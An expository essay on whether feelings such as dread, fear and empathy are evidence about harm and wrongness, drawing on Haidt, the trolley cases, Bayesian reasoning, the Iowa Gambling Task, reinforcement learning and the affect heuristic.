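# Emotion, Empathy and Fear as Evidence in Moral Judgement

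## What it means for a feeling to be evidence

People often take a feeling as a sign that an act will do harm or that it is wrong. They put off a decision because they dread it, or condemn a stranger's conduct because seeing it upsets them. Psychologists study where such feelings come from and how well they match what happens next. Philosophers ask whether a feeling can give someone a good reason to believe that an act is wrong, or only makes them more inclined to believe it. Much of the disagreement is about what the feeling is a sign of.

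Suppose a woman has written a message telling a friend who wants to be a novelist that the manuscript he has spent six years on is dull, and that his other friends laugh about it. All of this is true, but she has put it as cruelly as she could because he annoyed her that morning. As she is about to send the message, she feels dread.

### Prediction, value and verdict

Her dread might indicate any of three things. It might be a prediction that sending the message will cause harm, because he will be humiliated, give up writing or end the friendship. It might reflect a value judgement that his humiliation would be bad and so counts against sending it. Or it might be a moral verdict that sending it is wrong. In her case all three are probably correct, which makes them easy to confuse.

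A person can foresee a harm without any sense that it is bad. An enemy of the novelist could foresee the humiliation just as clearly and look forward to it. The philosopher David Hume made the same point about reasoning in general, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt restates it in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In Haidt's example, a person can infer that an action will kill many innocent people, but the inference alone does not count against the action for somebody who does not care about them. An act can also be right even though the person doing it foresees distress and thinks it bad, as when a doctor truthfully tells a patient that a tumour has spread.

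Haidt's article opens with a story designed to exclude harm. Julie and Mark, a sister and brother travelling in France, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear this immediately say it was wrong. They cite inbreeding or emotional damage, then remember that the story rules these out. Many eventually admit that they cannot explain their view, but they keep it. An earlier study by Haidt, Koller and Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about other offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that the acts hurt nobody but usually still called them wrong. How much watching an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about its harmful consequences did.

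The siblings are a doubtful example of a verdict with no prediction behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) gives a reply that draws on the philosophers Daniel Jacobson and Peter Railton. Sex between siblings carries a real risk of later misery, and people may respond to that risk even when they cannot put it into words. Julie and Mark took that risk, even if things turned out well. People also acquired the feeling in a world where such things tend to end badly, so it may not go away just because a psychologist stipulates that this case ended well. The reply is less convincing for the flag, because a wet flag carries no obvious risk of later misery.

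Some thefts cause no suffering. A guest might pocket a coin from the house of a rich collector who has forgotten that he owns it and will never look for it. The collector has lost property, which may be harm in a thin sense, but he won't suffer. Most people would probably still call the theft wrong. Kauppinen (2016), in *Empathy and Moral Judgment*, reports Jesse Prinz's argument that classing an act as stealing is enough to cause disapproval, without any thought of a suffering victim. Prinz also gives the example of tax evasion, where nobody can say exactly who suffers. Anyone who thinks guilt is only a prediction of suffering has to conclude that the guest's guilt is a mistake.

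Philosophers also hold the harm fixed and vary the act, using sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge above the track next to a very large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him in front of the trolley, which will kill him. Most people accept pulling the switch but recoil from the push. Since each act kills one and saves five, a feeling that tracked only the number of deaths would be the same in both cases. The two cases alone do not show whether the recoil is a response to something that bears on right and wrong, such as using a man's body as a tool, or to something morally irrelevant, such as the physical closeness of a shove.

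The distinction matters in practice because people can check a prediction. If the woman sends her message, she will find out how her friend takes it. His reply would not give her the same kind of check on whether humiliation is bad or whether she did wrong.

### The vocabulary

Affect is the felt goodness or badness of something, whether or not it amounts to a full emotion. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) compares affect to an alarm system. Negative affect goes with a possible threat and a need to act, while positive affect goes with safety. A mood is mild, lasting affect that isn't about anything in particular.

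An emotion has an object. Fear presents something as dangerous, guilt presents one's own act as wrong, and anger presents someone else as having done wrong. So an emotion can fit its object or fail to fit it. For example, fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous but not if it is harmless.

An emotion is integral to a judgement when the thing being judged arouses it, and incidental when it has an unrelated cause. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, give the example of an investor choosing between two funds. Her fear of losing the money is integral to the choice, while her fear about a speech she has to give is incidental. Lerner and colleagues treat integral affect as a defensible input to a decision, though they add that it can make decisions worse as well as better. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart when one is feeling them, and Västfjäll and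 colleagues describe how people mistake a current mood for a reaction to whatever they are considering. If the investor's dread comes from a bad night and too much coffee, it is not evidence about either fund.

Empathy covers two abilities. Emotional empathy, which Kauppinen calls affective empathy, is feeling something like what another person feels, because they feel it. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it. Writing a cruel message takes a lot of cognitive empathy, since the writer has to know which sentence will hurt. Compassion is concern for another's welfare, and it doesn't require sharing their feelings. A father can comfort a child who is terrified of a house spider without being afraid himself. Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" to mean shared feeling, but many writers now use it to mean concern.

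A moral intuition is a moral assessment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, often with affect. Haidt includes affect in his definition. He also insists that intuition is a form of cognition, so he contrasts intuition with step-by-step reasoning, not emotion with thought. The recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge is a moral intuition in this sense.

### Causing a judgement and supporting it

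Haidt mainly claims that quick intuitions cause most moral judgements, and that reasoning usually comes afterwards, in the way a lawyer builds a case for a client. He offers this as a description of how people judge, not as advice. He cites evidence that people who followed their moral intuitions on public policy have often brought about poor or disastrous results. So he could be right about the causes and the judgements could still be bad, because a feeling can cause a judgement without being evidence for it.

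*Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* (Deonna and Teroni, 2025) distinguishes between an emotion eliciting a value judgement and justifying it. Kauppinen gives the example of the photographs, published in September 2015, of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach. Many people had known for some time that refugees were risking their lives at sea, but apparently concluded that Europe had a duty to help only after seeing the pictures. The feeling surely helped to cause this belief, whether or not it also justified it. One could argue that it did justify it, because the pictures made people take in what they had been ignoring. One could equally argue that it did not, because people were moved by a single vivid child when the large and familiar number of refugees at risk had not moved them, and this is a poor way to arrive at a duty.

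Deonna and Teroni describe two ways in which an emotion might support a judgement. It might be a reliable sign of value, as a good thermometer is of temperature, or it might be an experience of value, somewhat as seeing is an experience of colour. On either account the support is defeasible: later evidence can cancel it, as when we learn that a witness is unreliable. The idea of a reliable sign is convenient here because reliability can be expressed in numbers.

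### How strong a sign is

The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives a version in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

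The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

As an invented example, suppose someone feels a pang of dread at 80% of the harmful acts she considers and 20% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. If 10% of the acts she considers are harmful, feeling dread raises the odds that an act is harmful from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

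Counting cases gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 acts are harmful, the alarm fires for 80 of them and for 180 of the 900 harmless acts, so 80 of its 260 alarms are correct. Although the alarm is right about 80% of harmful acts and 80% of harmless ones, more than two-thirds of its alarms are false because harmless acts are so much more common.

Suppose she then takes a job where blunt criticism is normal and does little damage, and her alarm fires for 60% of harmless acts there. The table shows the effect, and its last row covers an alarm that fires equally often for harmful and harmless acts. The starting probability of harm is 10% in every row.

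| Fires for harmful acts | Fires for harmless acts | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Probability of harm after an alarm | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | about 31% | about 3% |
| 80% | 60% | about 1.3 | about 13% | about 5% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the new setting the alarm still catches as many harmful acts as before and feels the same to her, but it has lost most of its value as evidence. It now raises her probability that an act is harmful only from 10% to about 13%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that, in general, what evidence shows depends on the conditions under which somebody observed it and on how common the thing in question is in the relevant population. With the original alarm, a starting probability of 50% would rise to 80%, and one of 1% would rise to about 4%.

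The absence of alarm is also evidence. In the first setting, the alarm stays quiet for 20% of harmful acts and 80% of harmless ones, a ratio of one quarter, so feeling calm lowers the probability of harm from 10% to about 3%. If an alarm fires equally often for harmful and harmless acts, neither its firing nor its silence is evidence, however intense the feeling. Someone who feels overwhelming dread before every difficult conversation cannot use that dread to tell which ones will go badly.

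There is some evidence that people expect difficult conversations to go worse than they do. In Dungan and Epley's *Surprisingly Good Talk* (2024), one partner in each of 50 couples predicted how the other would respond to an unresolved problem, then raised it. The partners who raised the problem met with less anger than they had expected, by 0.79 standard deviations, and a more positive response, by 1.16. On average, the other partners gave much the same account. Levine and Cohen had earlier asked people to give honest negative feedback to someone close to them, and UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that these people also expected honesty to be less pleasant than it was.

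A feeling can still be evidence if it is pessimistic in this way. Someone who always overestimates anger by the same amount can learn to correct for it. The feeling would be useless as evidence if it were no stronger before conversations that cause more anger, and Dungan and Epley's figures are more worrying on this point. Among the couples, the correlation between the anger people expected and the anger their partners reported was a modest 0.31. In a similar experiment with 23 pairs of roommates it was −0.03, which is practically zero, though 23 pairs is too few for a precise estimate. These experiments measured expectations rather than felt dread, and the conversations were attempts to mend something, so the woman with the cruel message may still be quite right about how it will be received.

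All of this concerns harm, where someone can count afterwards how often the alarm was right. The formula applies equally to the hypothesis that an act is wrong, but using it requires knowing how often the feeling accompanies wrong acts and how often it accompanies permissible ones. To find that out, one needs a way to tell which acts are wrong without relying on the same feeling. Much of the disagreement among philosophers in this area is about whether such a way exists.

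### Sentimentalists and rationalists

Philosophers who take feelings to be central to morality are called sentimentalists, and Hume and Smith are the classic examples. The label covers several claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes are logically independent. For example, someone can think that emotions explain people's moral judgements but deny that emotions justify any of them. The most relevant one here is the epistemic claim that some emotions are a source of moral knowledge, or at least of justified moral belief. Many of its defenders also say that nobody could know the basic moral truths without emotional experience.

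Rationalists hold that people can reach moral knowledge by reasoning. Philosophical intuitionists hold that an adequate understanding of certain self-evident moral propositions is enough to justify believing them. (Haidt also calls his theory intuitionist, but it is a claim about what causes judgements.) A rationalist has no reason to ignore a reliable feeling, and can accept that the woman's dread is decent evidence that her friend will be hurt. But the rationalist denies that she needs the dread, or anything like it, to know that sending the message would be wrong.

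## How feelings come to predict outcomes

The dread felt by the woman with the cruel message can be evidence about her friend only if something connects it to how such messages tend to turn out. That connection most likely comes from experience, since she has probably hurt people before and seen how they reacted. Most research on how such connections form has used card games and rats pressing levers, so it is about how feelings come to predict good and bad outcomes and bears less directly on right and wrong.

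### The somatic marker hypothesis

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa developed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why some patients with brain damage made bad decisions even though they reasoned well on tests. One patient, known as EVR, lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides because of a brain tumour. This region, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps bring affect into decisions. EVR still did as well as other people, or better, on tests of reasoning, memory and even social knowledge. But he could not plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. The Iowa group then found that EVR and similar patients had trouble expressing and experiencing emotion (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, *The somatic marker hypothesis*, 2006). Damasio suspected that this caused their bad decisions.

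"Somatic" means bodily. Suppose a man lends money to a charming acquaintance and never gets it back. When he realises this, his stomach tightens and his heart speeds up. On Damasio's account, his brain links that bodily state to the kind of deal that caused it. The next time a charming acquaintance asks for a loan, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex brings back some of the old state. Either his body changes again, or his brain represents the change without waiting for his body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. The unpleasant state marks lending as a bad option. It keeps his attention on the danger and may lead him to drop the idea at once, leaving fewer options to think through. He might notice the marker as a gut feeling, or it might influence him without his noticing.

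A somatic marker is a learned prediction. Damasio thinks markers help most when a situation is too complicated or uncertain to weigh every pro and con. Someone without markers would have to rely on that reasoning alone, and would either dither or pick an option that other people would dismiss immediately.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others at Iowa designed a card game to test patients like EVR. The player gets $2,000 in play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Nobody tells her how long the game will last. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a loss. Zapata, Comay and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task*, give the standard payoffs:

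| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B have the bigger wins but lose money in the long run. In the first experiment (1994), 44 healthy people gradually moved to C and D. Six patients with damage that included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring A and B until the end.

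In 1996 the Iowa group also measured skin conductance, which rises briefly when people are aroused and sweat slightly. Seven patients and twelve healthy players all showed this response after wins and losses. After a while the healthy players also began to respond in the seconds before they took a card, more strongly before cards from the bad decks. The patients never developed these anticipatory responses.

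The most famous result came in 1997, when the researchers repeatedly interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they knew. The healthy players started responding to the bad decks and favouring the good ones while they still said they had no idea which were which. Three of them never worked out how the game was set up but still played normally. Half of the patients did work it out and kept choosing badly.

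If this is right, a feeling can be valuable evidence. When a player's body responds to the bad decks before she has any idea which they are, her unease gives her information she doesn't otherwise have. But if her unease comes from what she has already noticed, it adds nothing, and treating both her belief about a deck and her unease about it as reasons to avoid it would count the same evidence twice.

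### Whether the feeling comes before the knowledge

The researchers in the 1997 study asked players to tell them all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. These questions were vague, and people may not mention a tentative hunch when answering them. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, named the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one, and estimated how much each deck paid, how often it lost and how much it lost. Those estimates imply an expected result per card. If a student had noticed that deck B pays $100 per card and loses $1,250 about once in ten cards, her estimates would imply a result of 100 − 0.1 × 1,250, or −$25.

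Every time Maia and McClelland asked, most of the students could pick out one of the two better decks. They counted a deck as better if it had paid that student more so far, because the $100 decks do look best at the start. The students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, and nearly all who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choice. Maia and McClelland add that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before they had any hunch was not statistically significant.

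This doesn't prove that the students' knowledge guided their play. They may have put their impressions into words only because someone asked, and nobody measured their skin responses. Maia and McClelland conclude that unconscious markers aren't needed to explain how people play.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis never depended on feelings being unconscious or arriving before knowledge. The hypothesis is that emotional signals help people act on what they know. Bechara and colleagues put more weight on the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They ask why these patients had no anticipatory responses if such responses are just a result of knowing.

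Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the damage might cut both the route from knowledge to action and the route from knowledge to the sweat glands. The missing skin response would then be a second symptom of the injury and would not explain the bad choices.

They also offer a different explanation of how the patients play. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss of $1,250, so a player has to abandon a deck that had won her money every time until then. Patients with this kind of damage are often bad at dropping a habit that no longer brings rewards, even when they can say that it doesn't. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, the patients played about as well as everybody else. Bechara and colleagues respond that dropping a habit itself requires an emotional "stop" signal, which would be a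 somatic marker. They may be right, but the hypothesis then becomes harder to test, because both explanations would predict the same behaviour.

The skin responses are also ambiguous, because sweating indicates arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. In the standard game, the bad decks also have the largest swings between winning and losing. Tomb and colleagues rearranged the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger swings, and players then responded more strongly before cards from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. The Iowa group suggested that the response marked something good in this version and something bad in the original. But a player can't use a signal that rises for both to decide which deck to avoid, so she would need another signal, which the Iowa group had not identified. In their review, Dunn and colleagues list this ambiguity among the main weaknesses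 of the evidence, along with the ease of working out the payoffs and the lack of evidence that bodily feedback causes better play. They call the theory elegant but say that it needs more support to remain tenable.

### How much the skin response predicts

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined results from healthy players in two meta-analyses. In the first, covering 15 studies and 1,147 people, players with stronger anticipatory responses tended to do better at the game. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in the response accounted for about 5% of the variation in performance.

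The other meta-analysis tested whether players respond more strongly before bad cards than before good ones, which bears more directly on whether the response is a useful sign. Across eight studies they did, but the correlation was only 0.10. The two studies with the strongest correlations, 0.73 and 0.77, had 12 participants each. The largest study had 445 participants and a correlation of 0.09. Simonovic and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, so the true correlation could be even lower.

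If responses before good and bad cards follow two bell curves just far enough apart to produce a correlation of 0.10, about 54% of bad cards and 46% of good cards would come after an above-average response. This gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.2. An above-average response would therefore raise a player's probability that the card is bad from 50% to about 54%.

Later experiments haven't made the case much stronger. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) used a simpler game with two options. One option won half the time. In the first of two experiments, the other won 70% of the time for 40 rounds, then 30% of the time without warning. People found the better option and partly adjusted when it changed. But their anticipatory responses didn't reliably predict good choices in either experiment,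 each of which had 36 participants.

Zapata and colleagues returned to the question of awareness in two experiments, one with 44 people online and one with 47 in a laboratory. They asked players to rate their confidence after each choice, before seeing the result. A player who is more confident about good cards than bad ones has some awareness of which is which, even if she can't explain it. Players with more of this awareness generally chose better. Very few chose well without it, while a larger number had it and still chose badly. Zapata and colleagues conclude that awareness is necessary for good play but not sufficient. However, average play did not rise above chance in either experiment, so there was little good play to explain. They also took no bodily measurements.

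Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, point out that many earlier analyses averaged each person's responses over the whole game. Those averages show whether people who sweat more play better, perhaps only because they are paying attention, but the hypothesis is about what happens from one card to the next. When they reanalysed data from 49 players, a response one standard deviation above a player's own average went with 14% higher odds that she would take a risky card. This seemed to apply mainly to the first 30 cards, though the evidence for a change over time was weak. They see the result as consistent with somatic markers. But if the response was a warning, it didn't stop the player from taking the card, and she may simply have been excited about the gamble.

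Other recent studies are small and less direct. Hamelin (2025), in *Interoception decision and stress*, reports that among 35 business students, those with stronger anticipatory responses in a guessing game did better at the Iowa task. Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025), in *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, found that the better players among 42 students blinked less strongly at sudden loud noises. They measured this after the game, so it probably reflects general mood or temperament and is weak evidence about learned reactions to particular decks. Yoshimaru and Okazaki (2026), in *Cognitive and Emotional Predictors of Decision-Making in Adults*, compared 46 people's results at ten stages of the game with ten measures of thinking and emotional control. They found some links with attention and working memory and none with emotional control, but only three of the hundred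 correlations were statistically significant, and chance would produce about five.

Experience produces bodily reactions that come before a choice, at least in some people, but the Iowa task gives little reason to think that healthy players learn much from these reactions that they haven't already noticed. The evidence that learning attaches value to actions comes from separate research that doesn't rely on measuring sweat.

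### Model-free and model-based learning

A learner can use past outcomes to guide future choices in two ways, which Kool (2018) describes as model-free and model-based strategies. A model-free learner gradually builds up a value for each action from experience, without representing why the reward or punishment followed. A model-based learner learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. The model-free strategy is a version of the law of effect, an old principle in psychology that animals repeat actions that led to reward.

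A common rule for updating that value is:

V_new = V_old + a(r − V_old)

Here V is the value of the action and r is the reward or punishment that just followed it. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a single outcome changes the value. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected.

Suppose a manager ridicules a new employee each time she asks a question in a meeting. The ridicule counts as −10, the learning rate is 0.3, and the value of asking a question starts at 0.

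- After the first meeting it is 0 + 0.3 × (−10 − 0) = −3.
- After the second it is −3 + 0.3 × (−10 + 3) = −5.1.
- After the third it is −5.1 + 0.3 × (−10 + 5.1) = −6.57.

Each step is smaller than the last because the ridicule is less of a surprise. After ten meetings the value would be about −9.7. The value is a running average that gives recent outcomes the most weight, so it can be a good guide to what usually happens.

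However, she couldn't tell from the value alone whether she faced a mild penalty every time or a harsher one some of the time. The value would hover around −5 if the manager ridiculed her only half the time, and it would settle at −5 if he gave her a milder rebuke worth −5 every time. She also couldn't tell that the manager was the cause.

With model-based learning, she could work out that this particular man dislikes interruptions and that other managers don't. On the day he leaves the company, she can conclude, without asking a question, that questions are now safe. But the model-free value is still −6.57 that day, and it will stay there until she asks a question and gets a different response.

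The rule is only about numbers, so it doesn't imply that a value of −6.57 feels like dread. Those who apply it to moral feelings make the extra assumption, which seems reasonable, that people experience a strongly negative value as an aversion to the act.

### Why avoidance keeps old aversions alive

Suppose the new manager welcomes questions, so that r is now 0. If the employee keeps asking them, the value of asking rises from −6.57 to −4.6, then −3.2, then −2.3, and her unease should fade over a few weeks of meetings. But keeping quiet has a higher value, 0, so she doesn't ask. She then has no outcome to learn from, and the value of asking could stay at −6.57 for years after the danger has gone.

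Nothing seems wrong to her. She avoids asking questions and nobody ridicules her, which is exactly what she would see if the danger were still there.

She tends to correct mistakes in the other direction. If she wrongly felt that asking was safe, she would ask, suffer for it and learn. So a learner who avoids whatever feels bad will keep more of her false alarms than of her false reassurances. The same thing can happen with our impressions of other people. Wright and Rakow cite Jerker Denrell's observation that we form these impressions from a sample of encounters and then use them to decide whom to see again. Someone who makes a bad first impression on an off day may never get the chance to correct it. This could also help explain why the couples in Dungan and Epley's study expected more anger than they encountered, since people who put off difficult conversations get few chances to find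 out how they go.

Occasional experiments would solve the problem, but slowly. At this learning rate, the employee needs to ask six harmless questions to bring the value above −1. If she asks one every twenty meetings, that takes about 120 meetings. She could learn faster by watching a colleague ask questions or by being told that the new manager likes questions, provided that this affects her feeling as well as her beliefs.

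### The devaluation experiment

Experiments with rats, such as the well-known ones Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran in the early 1980s, can separate the two kinds of learning. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, with the lever absent, the experimenter lets the rat eat the same food and makes it ill, so that it no longer wants the food. Finally the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now produces no food.

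The last detail means the rat learns nothing new about the food from pressing. If it uses model-based learning, it can work out that there is no point in pressing, because it already knows that pressing brings this food and that the food is now disgusting. If it uses model-free learning, pressing still has the high value it built up earlier, because the illness followed eating and not pressing. The rat should then press as before.

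Rats given a moderate amount of training to press a lever for food press much less once the food has made them ill. With much more training, they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food the lever used to deliver. This effect of long training has been harder to find in humans. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce it and failed each time, so it isn't safe to assume that anything people have done often enough becomes independent of its results.

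### Feelings about acts and feelings about results

Cushman (2013) applies this distinction to morality. He proposes that moral conflict is between a value attached to an action and a value attached to an outcome, rather than between emotion and reason, as psychologists often explain it. Even the main defenders of the contrast between emotion and reason admit that it has problems. Someone who wants to save the five people on the trolley track presumably cares about them, which involves emotion. In the footbridge case, pushing a man has a bad value of its own, while the model-based system favours whatever saves the most lives. Most people have got into trouble for shoving somebody, usually as young children, but few have for pulling a switch. This would explain why pushing the man feels so much worse than pulling a switch, although the number of deaths is the same.

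The psychologist Molly Crockett proposed a related account in the same year and added a third system, made up of Pavlovian responses, which are automatic tendencies to approach or withdraw that can interrupt planning. A person who imagines pushing the man may think of his death first, recoil, and never properly consider the five who would live. On this account, she is recoiling from a real harm in the case, even though this stops her from weighing the deaths of the five.

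If some feelings attach to acts themselves, people should feel them even when they know the act will hurt nobody. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Simulating Murder* by asking people to carry out violent acts that they knew were pretend and harmless, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. To gauge stress, the researchers measured how much the small blood vessels away from the centre of the body narrowed.

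The participants' blood vessels narrowed more when they performed pretended acts of harm, such as a shooting, than when they watched them or performed harmless actions that took the same physical effort. So exertion doesn't explain the result. Distress at the thought of a victim doesn't simply explain it either, since people who watch a pretended shooting can imagine the victim just as well. *Simulating Murder* also reports that people with stronger responses of this kind were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

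The result resembles the behaviour of the rats that kept pressing the lever. The person knows the bad outcome has gone, but the act still feels bad. Other explanations are possible. Pulling the trigger may make the imagined injury more vivid than watching someone else pull it. A participant may also slightly doubt that the gun is fake, or dislike how she looks pointing it at someone. And the experiment can't show that past punishment produced the aversion, since hardly any of the participants can have learned about shooting people by trial and error. Any learning would have to come from milder acts or from what others told them.

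Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) looked for the same distinction in people's moral judgements. They asked people how upset they would be to see someone hurt, for instance by falling down the stairs, and how upset they would be to do something that looks violent but is harmless, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In four experiments, dislike of the harmless act was the better predictor of how strongly people condemned harmful behaviour in dilemmas. A fifth experiment varied the act and the amount of suffering separately, and both made a large difference to people's judgements. So empathy with victims also contributes to condemnation.

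Ayars (2016) accepts that the learning account is worth pursuing but thinks it leaves a good deal unexplained. People learn to dislike many actions they don't consider wrong. A person who has burned her hand several times will hesitate before touching a stove, but she doesn't disapprove of people who touch stoves. Something besides a negative value must turn an aversion into a moral judgement. The account also implies that people with different histories of reward and punishment should make different moral judgements, other things being equal, and Ayars found very little evidence on whether they do. Finally, a value attached to a movement can't easily explain why people care whether someone pushed a man on purpose or by accident, since the movement may be the same in both cases.

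If Cushman is even partly right, an aversion to an act is evidence about its results only in circumstances like those in which the person acquired it. Outside a theatre, stabbing people nearly always injures them, so a horror of stabbing is an excellent guide to harm. An actor who stabs someone on stage feels the same horror at every performance, but there it is no guide to whether anyone will get hurt. He can check that by pressing the blade against his own hand. The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Railton disagree about how far people should trust moral intuitions learned in this way.

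## Fear as a measure of danger

Fear is more plausible than most feelings as evidence about harm, because fear is about danger. A woman who is afraid while her small son climbs a tree sees the climb as a threat to something she values. Her fear is fitting if the climb really puts him in danger. Both fear and danger come in degrees, so anyone who relies on fear also needs to know whether more fear means more danger.

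One common way to measure danger is to multiply how bad a harm would be by how likely it is. By this measure, a 10% chance of a broken arm is ten times as dangerous as a 1% chance. Fear need not match this scale exactly to help people choose between dangers, but it should at least be stronger for the larger ones.

### Fear, anxiety, dread and belief

Fear is different from believing that something is risky. An old roofer can know that falls kill roofers and feel no fear on the ladder, while many nervous passengers know their plane is very unlikely to crash. Psychologists often use "fear" for a reaction to a definite threat close at hand and "anxiety" for a vaguer unease about what might happen. A mother feels fear when the branch her son is climbing on bends, and anxiety ten years later when he is out late and hasn't called. Dread looks ahead to something bad that may be certain, such as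 a funeral.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) also distinguishes the feelings people have while deciding from the feelings they expect to have afterwards. A gambler may calmly predict that he will regret losing. Theories of choice had long included that expected regret among the outcomes to weigh, but had mostly left out the fear he might feel just before he bets.

### The affect heuristic

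People tend to think a technology is safe and useful if they like it, and dangerous and not much use if they dislike it. This is odd, because people rarely put up with something very dangerous unless it brings large benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggest that people take a shortcut, judging both how risky and how beneficial something like nuclear power is by how they feel about it.

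If so, people in a hurry should rely on the shortcut more. In the first of two experiments, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had to give each rating within roughly five seconds. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 for the average hurried student and −0.33 for the average student in the other group. This is weak evidence, because the difference fell just short of significance even on a lenient test, and the hurried students were only about a second faster per rating.

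In the other experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, then rated them again after reading a paragraph about either the risks or the benefits of each. A paragraph about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits. Individual students were less consistent. The paragraphs shifted the rating they addressed in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

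*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change in whichever rating the paragraph did not mention.

| What the paragraph described | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
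| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The effect is real, except that learning that a technology is not very useful doesn't make people think it more dangerous. But Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that affect causes it. People may take "risky" to mean "bad". They may also infer that an industry with a good safety record is well run and therefore productive, an inference that involves no feeling.

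If the affect explanation is right, treating unease as a sign of danger can mislead people. Suppose a woman learns that a new reactor will halve her electricity bill, and she begins to feel better about the reactor. She has learned nothing about the chance of an accident. If she takes her calm as a sign that the reactor is safe, she is treating a lower bill as evidence of safety.

### Risk as feelings

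In the affect heuristic, a feeling changes what people think about a risk. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that fear can also lead people to act against their own judgment of the risk. On their account, a person estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, and separately reacts to it with fear. Her fear depends partly on the estimate, but also on other things, such as how easily she can picture the harm and how soon it might happen. When her fear doesn't match her estimate, she often acts on the fear.

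In one of their studies, 115 students imagined finding out that their taxi driver was drunk and having to choose between staying in the taxi and walking five miles. On average, students expected to be more worried than a typical student would be, and more likely to get out. Those who expected a bigger difference in worry also tended to expect a bigger difference in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.58. This fits the idea that worry drives the choice, but the students were only imagining the ride, and a student who had decided to get out might have inferred from that decision that she would be worried.

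Ned Welch, who co-wrote the paper, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the time came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. In another version with 62 students, half watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before deciding. Only 6% of them agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of the others, even though the film gave them no evidence about how the class would react to a joke.

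Both groups were small. In a larger series of experiments, with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and colleagues tested whether prompting people with a good or bad experience changed how much risk they would take. They found no systematic effect. People who felt better did take more risks, but the results gave little support to the idea that fear in particular makes people cautious after bad times.

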